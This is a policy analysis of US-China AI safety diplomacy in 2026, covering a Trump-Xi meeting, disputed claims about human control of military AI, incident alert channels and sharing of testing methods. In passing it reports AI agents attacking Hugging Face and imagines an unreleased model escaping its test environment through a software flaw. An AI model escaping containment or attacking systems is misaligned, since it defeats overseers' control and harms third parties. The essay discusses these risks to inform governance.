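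Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The official Chinese account does not mention a round of the AI dialogue, the incident channel or military decisions.

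Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the planned date of the next dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the November round as a separate meeting. The Trump administration may count the presidents' conversation as part of the dialogue. Either way, neither government is known to have published a definition of an incident, an exchange of testing methods or a list of people who would answer the channel.

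Bessent made the strongest claim about Shenzhen after he returned. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump mentioned only "joint guardrails" and gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*.

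Bessent also changed how he described the agreement, speaking first of "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". A warship's defences may have to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds. The first version would forbid them to do so without human involvement, but the other two probably would not.

The claim is plausible because it would extend what Biden and Xi said in Lima and fits Xi's repeated call for human control. But Xi's published remarks are about AI in general. Perhaps the presidents agreed on a principle and Bessent filled in the details, or perhaps they discussed military decisions and China chose not to publish that part. Only one side has described the understanding, and it has done so in three different ways, so Chinese and American officers have very little to follow.

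Even a clear version would leave room for mistakes. In September CNN reported that an AI system used by American intelligence analysts had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. In Chinese state television's retelling, American forces were preparing to board when an officer rechecked the report and discovered that a chatbot had helped to write it. People were involved throughout, but until then they were unknowingly acting on a machine's error. Requiring officers to know which intelligence comes from AI might have helped more than requiring them to approve the operation.

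Neither government could easily check such a promise. Software determines whether a weapon waits for human approval, and the weapon's owner can change that software quickly and invisibly. China, as the follower, might be more tempted to do so. If it feared that American AI could locate and destroy its missiles, it might want its own forces to react before anyone had time to confer.

The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that decisions on tariff cuts and the trade truce will probably be made at that meeting, so AI will compete with trade for their attention.

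### What each government wants

Xi set out China's position most fully in Washington. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he said the two AI powers compete but have even more room to cooperate, and each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He wanted them to continue discussing AI's risks and benefits, prevent its abuse, and keep it under human control so that it serves human progress.

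The line about guarding against each other was a polite objection to export controls. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that China has criticised American limits on chips and other inputs, and Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. China sees safety and access as linked. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

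China also wants more countries to take part in governing AI. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Countries that are behind in AI have an obvious interest in that principle, but there are other reasons to share the technology. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, Hugging Face's staff could not use closed American models for defence because of the models' safeguards. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that they had used an open Chinese model instead.

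The American position is that safety talks should not slow the United States down or reduce its lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same contrast between the presidents on the day they met in Shenzhen. Bessent considers an agreement to keep humans involved in military operations separate from competition. He argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. On 10 November, he told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

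Asking China to exchange methods for testing models before release is somewhat at odds with opposing rules that would make American companies use those methods. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent's agenda included pre-release checks, but China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention them.

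Still, Trump was partly right about China's position. Xi spoke of control, governance and preventing misuse, and did not propose that either country slow down. The two governments disagree about chips and who should write the rules, but in these talks neither has asked the other for the kind of limit that Amodei and the planners of a verified slowdown have in mind.

### The case for starting small

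Specialists in both countries expect modest cooperation at most. In a collection of Chinese views published by the newsletter aisafetychina, one Tsinghua University scholar calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends cooperating in narrow areas where both sides clearly share a risk. She suggests technical exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises based on imagined incidents, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about real ones. She worries most about AI that gives terrorists and criminals the means for cyber or biological attacks, and about malfunctions that look like deliberate attacks. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise thinks the two governments could begin by exchanging limited, nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder this.

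These proposals avoid the main difficulty of larger agreements, because an incident alert doesn't change which country is ahead, so the follower needs no compensation. Even a government that cares only about itself gains from receiving alerts. Neither side needs inspectors, because a government that withholds warnings gains little and risks a dangerous misunderstanding.

Exercises may be the most useful suggestion on the list. Officials could imagine the Australian intrusion happening on a Chinese or American network and work through who would learn of it, whom they would call and what they would say. This would expose the gaps in the channel within a day without revealing anything about either country's models.

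Critics can fairly object that all this does nothing to slow the race. The September agreement sets no limits on compute, training or deployment, and Bessent has presented this as an advantage. The agreement might even make racing easier, because a president who believes a hotline will contain any accident may worry less about causing one and so have less reason to hold back.

The objection is accurate about what the talks have achieved, but it is a poor reason to stop them. An accidental war would be a disaster whether or not the race continues. Any later limit would also need some of the same groundwork, including an agreed definition of a serious loss of control and officials who know each other. The danger is in treating the channel as a substitute for restraint. The Geneva talks produced a "constructive" meeting and then nothing, and the new dialogue could end the same way unless officials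 put something specific in writing.

### Does it help the follower?

The other criticism is that the talks give China information or diplomatic cover. Accidents with frontier models will usually happen first in the country with the best models, so the United States would probably send more warnings than it received. If it warned that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment by finding an unknown software flaw, Beijing would learn what that model can do. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, revealing such capabilities could intensify a close race.

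A well-designed alert would avoid most of this. The other government needs to know which systems the incident has affected, whether it is continuing, and how to block it, but not how the developers trained the model. American companies also publish accounts of many such incidents, so a private warning might reveal little that China would not read later.

Testing methods are riskier to share, because a developer could learn from a good test for dangerous abilities what its model still can't do, then train the model to do it. The United States could keep the test questions secret and share only the general procedure, such as how to check whether a model's safeguards work. The United States would benefit if Chinese companies used such a procedure, since Kimi K3's safeguards did little to prevent attacks.

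Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control echoed what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier and let Beijing appear as the responsible party. That language commits China to nothing in particular. Trump also gets diplomatic cover, because he can point to a dialogue while rejecting regulation at home and abroad. China's better image would harm the United States only if it won China something real, such as looser export controls, and so far it hasn't. The Commerce Department restricted rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards.

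Alerts also carry a risk for both countries. Each one is evidence that the sender's AI is unsafe, and Tan's model suggests that a series of honest warnings could make the other state hurry to deploy first. The two governments could reduce that risk by following each warning with an account of what went wrong and what the developer has changed, but this would take more openness than either has yet offered.
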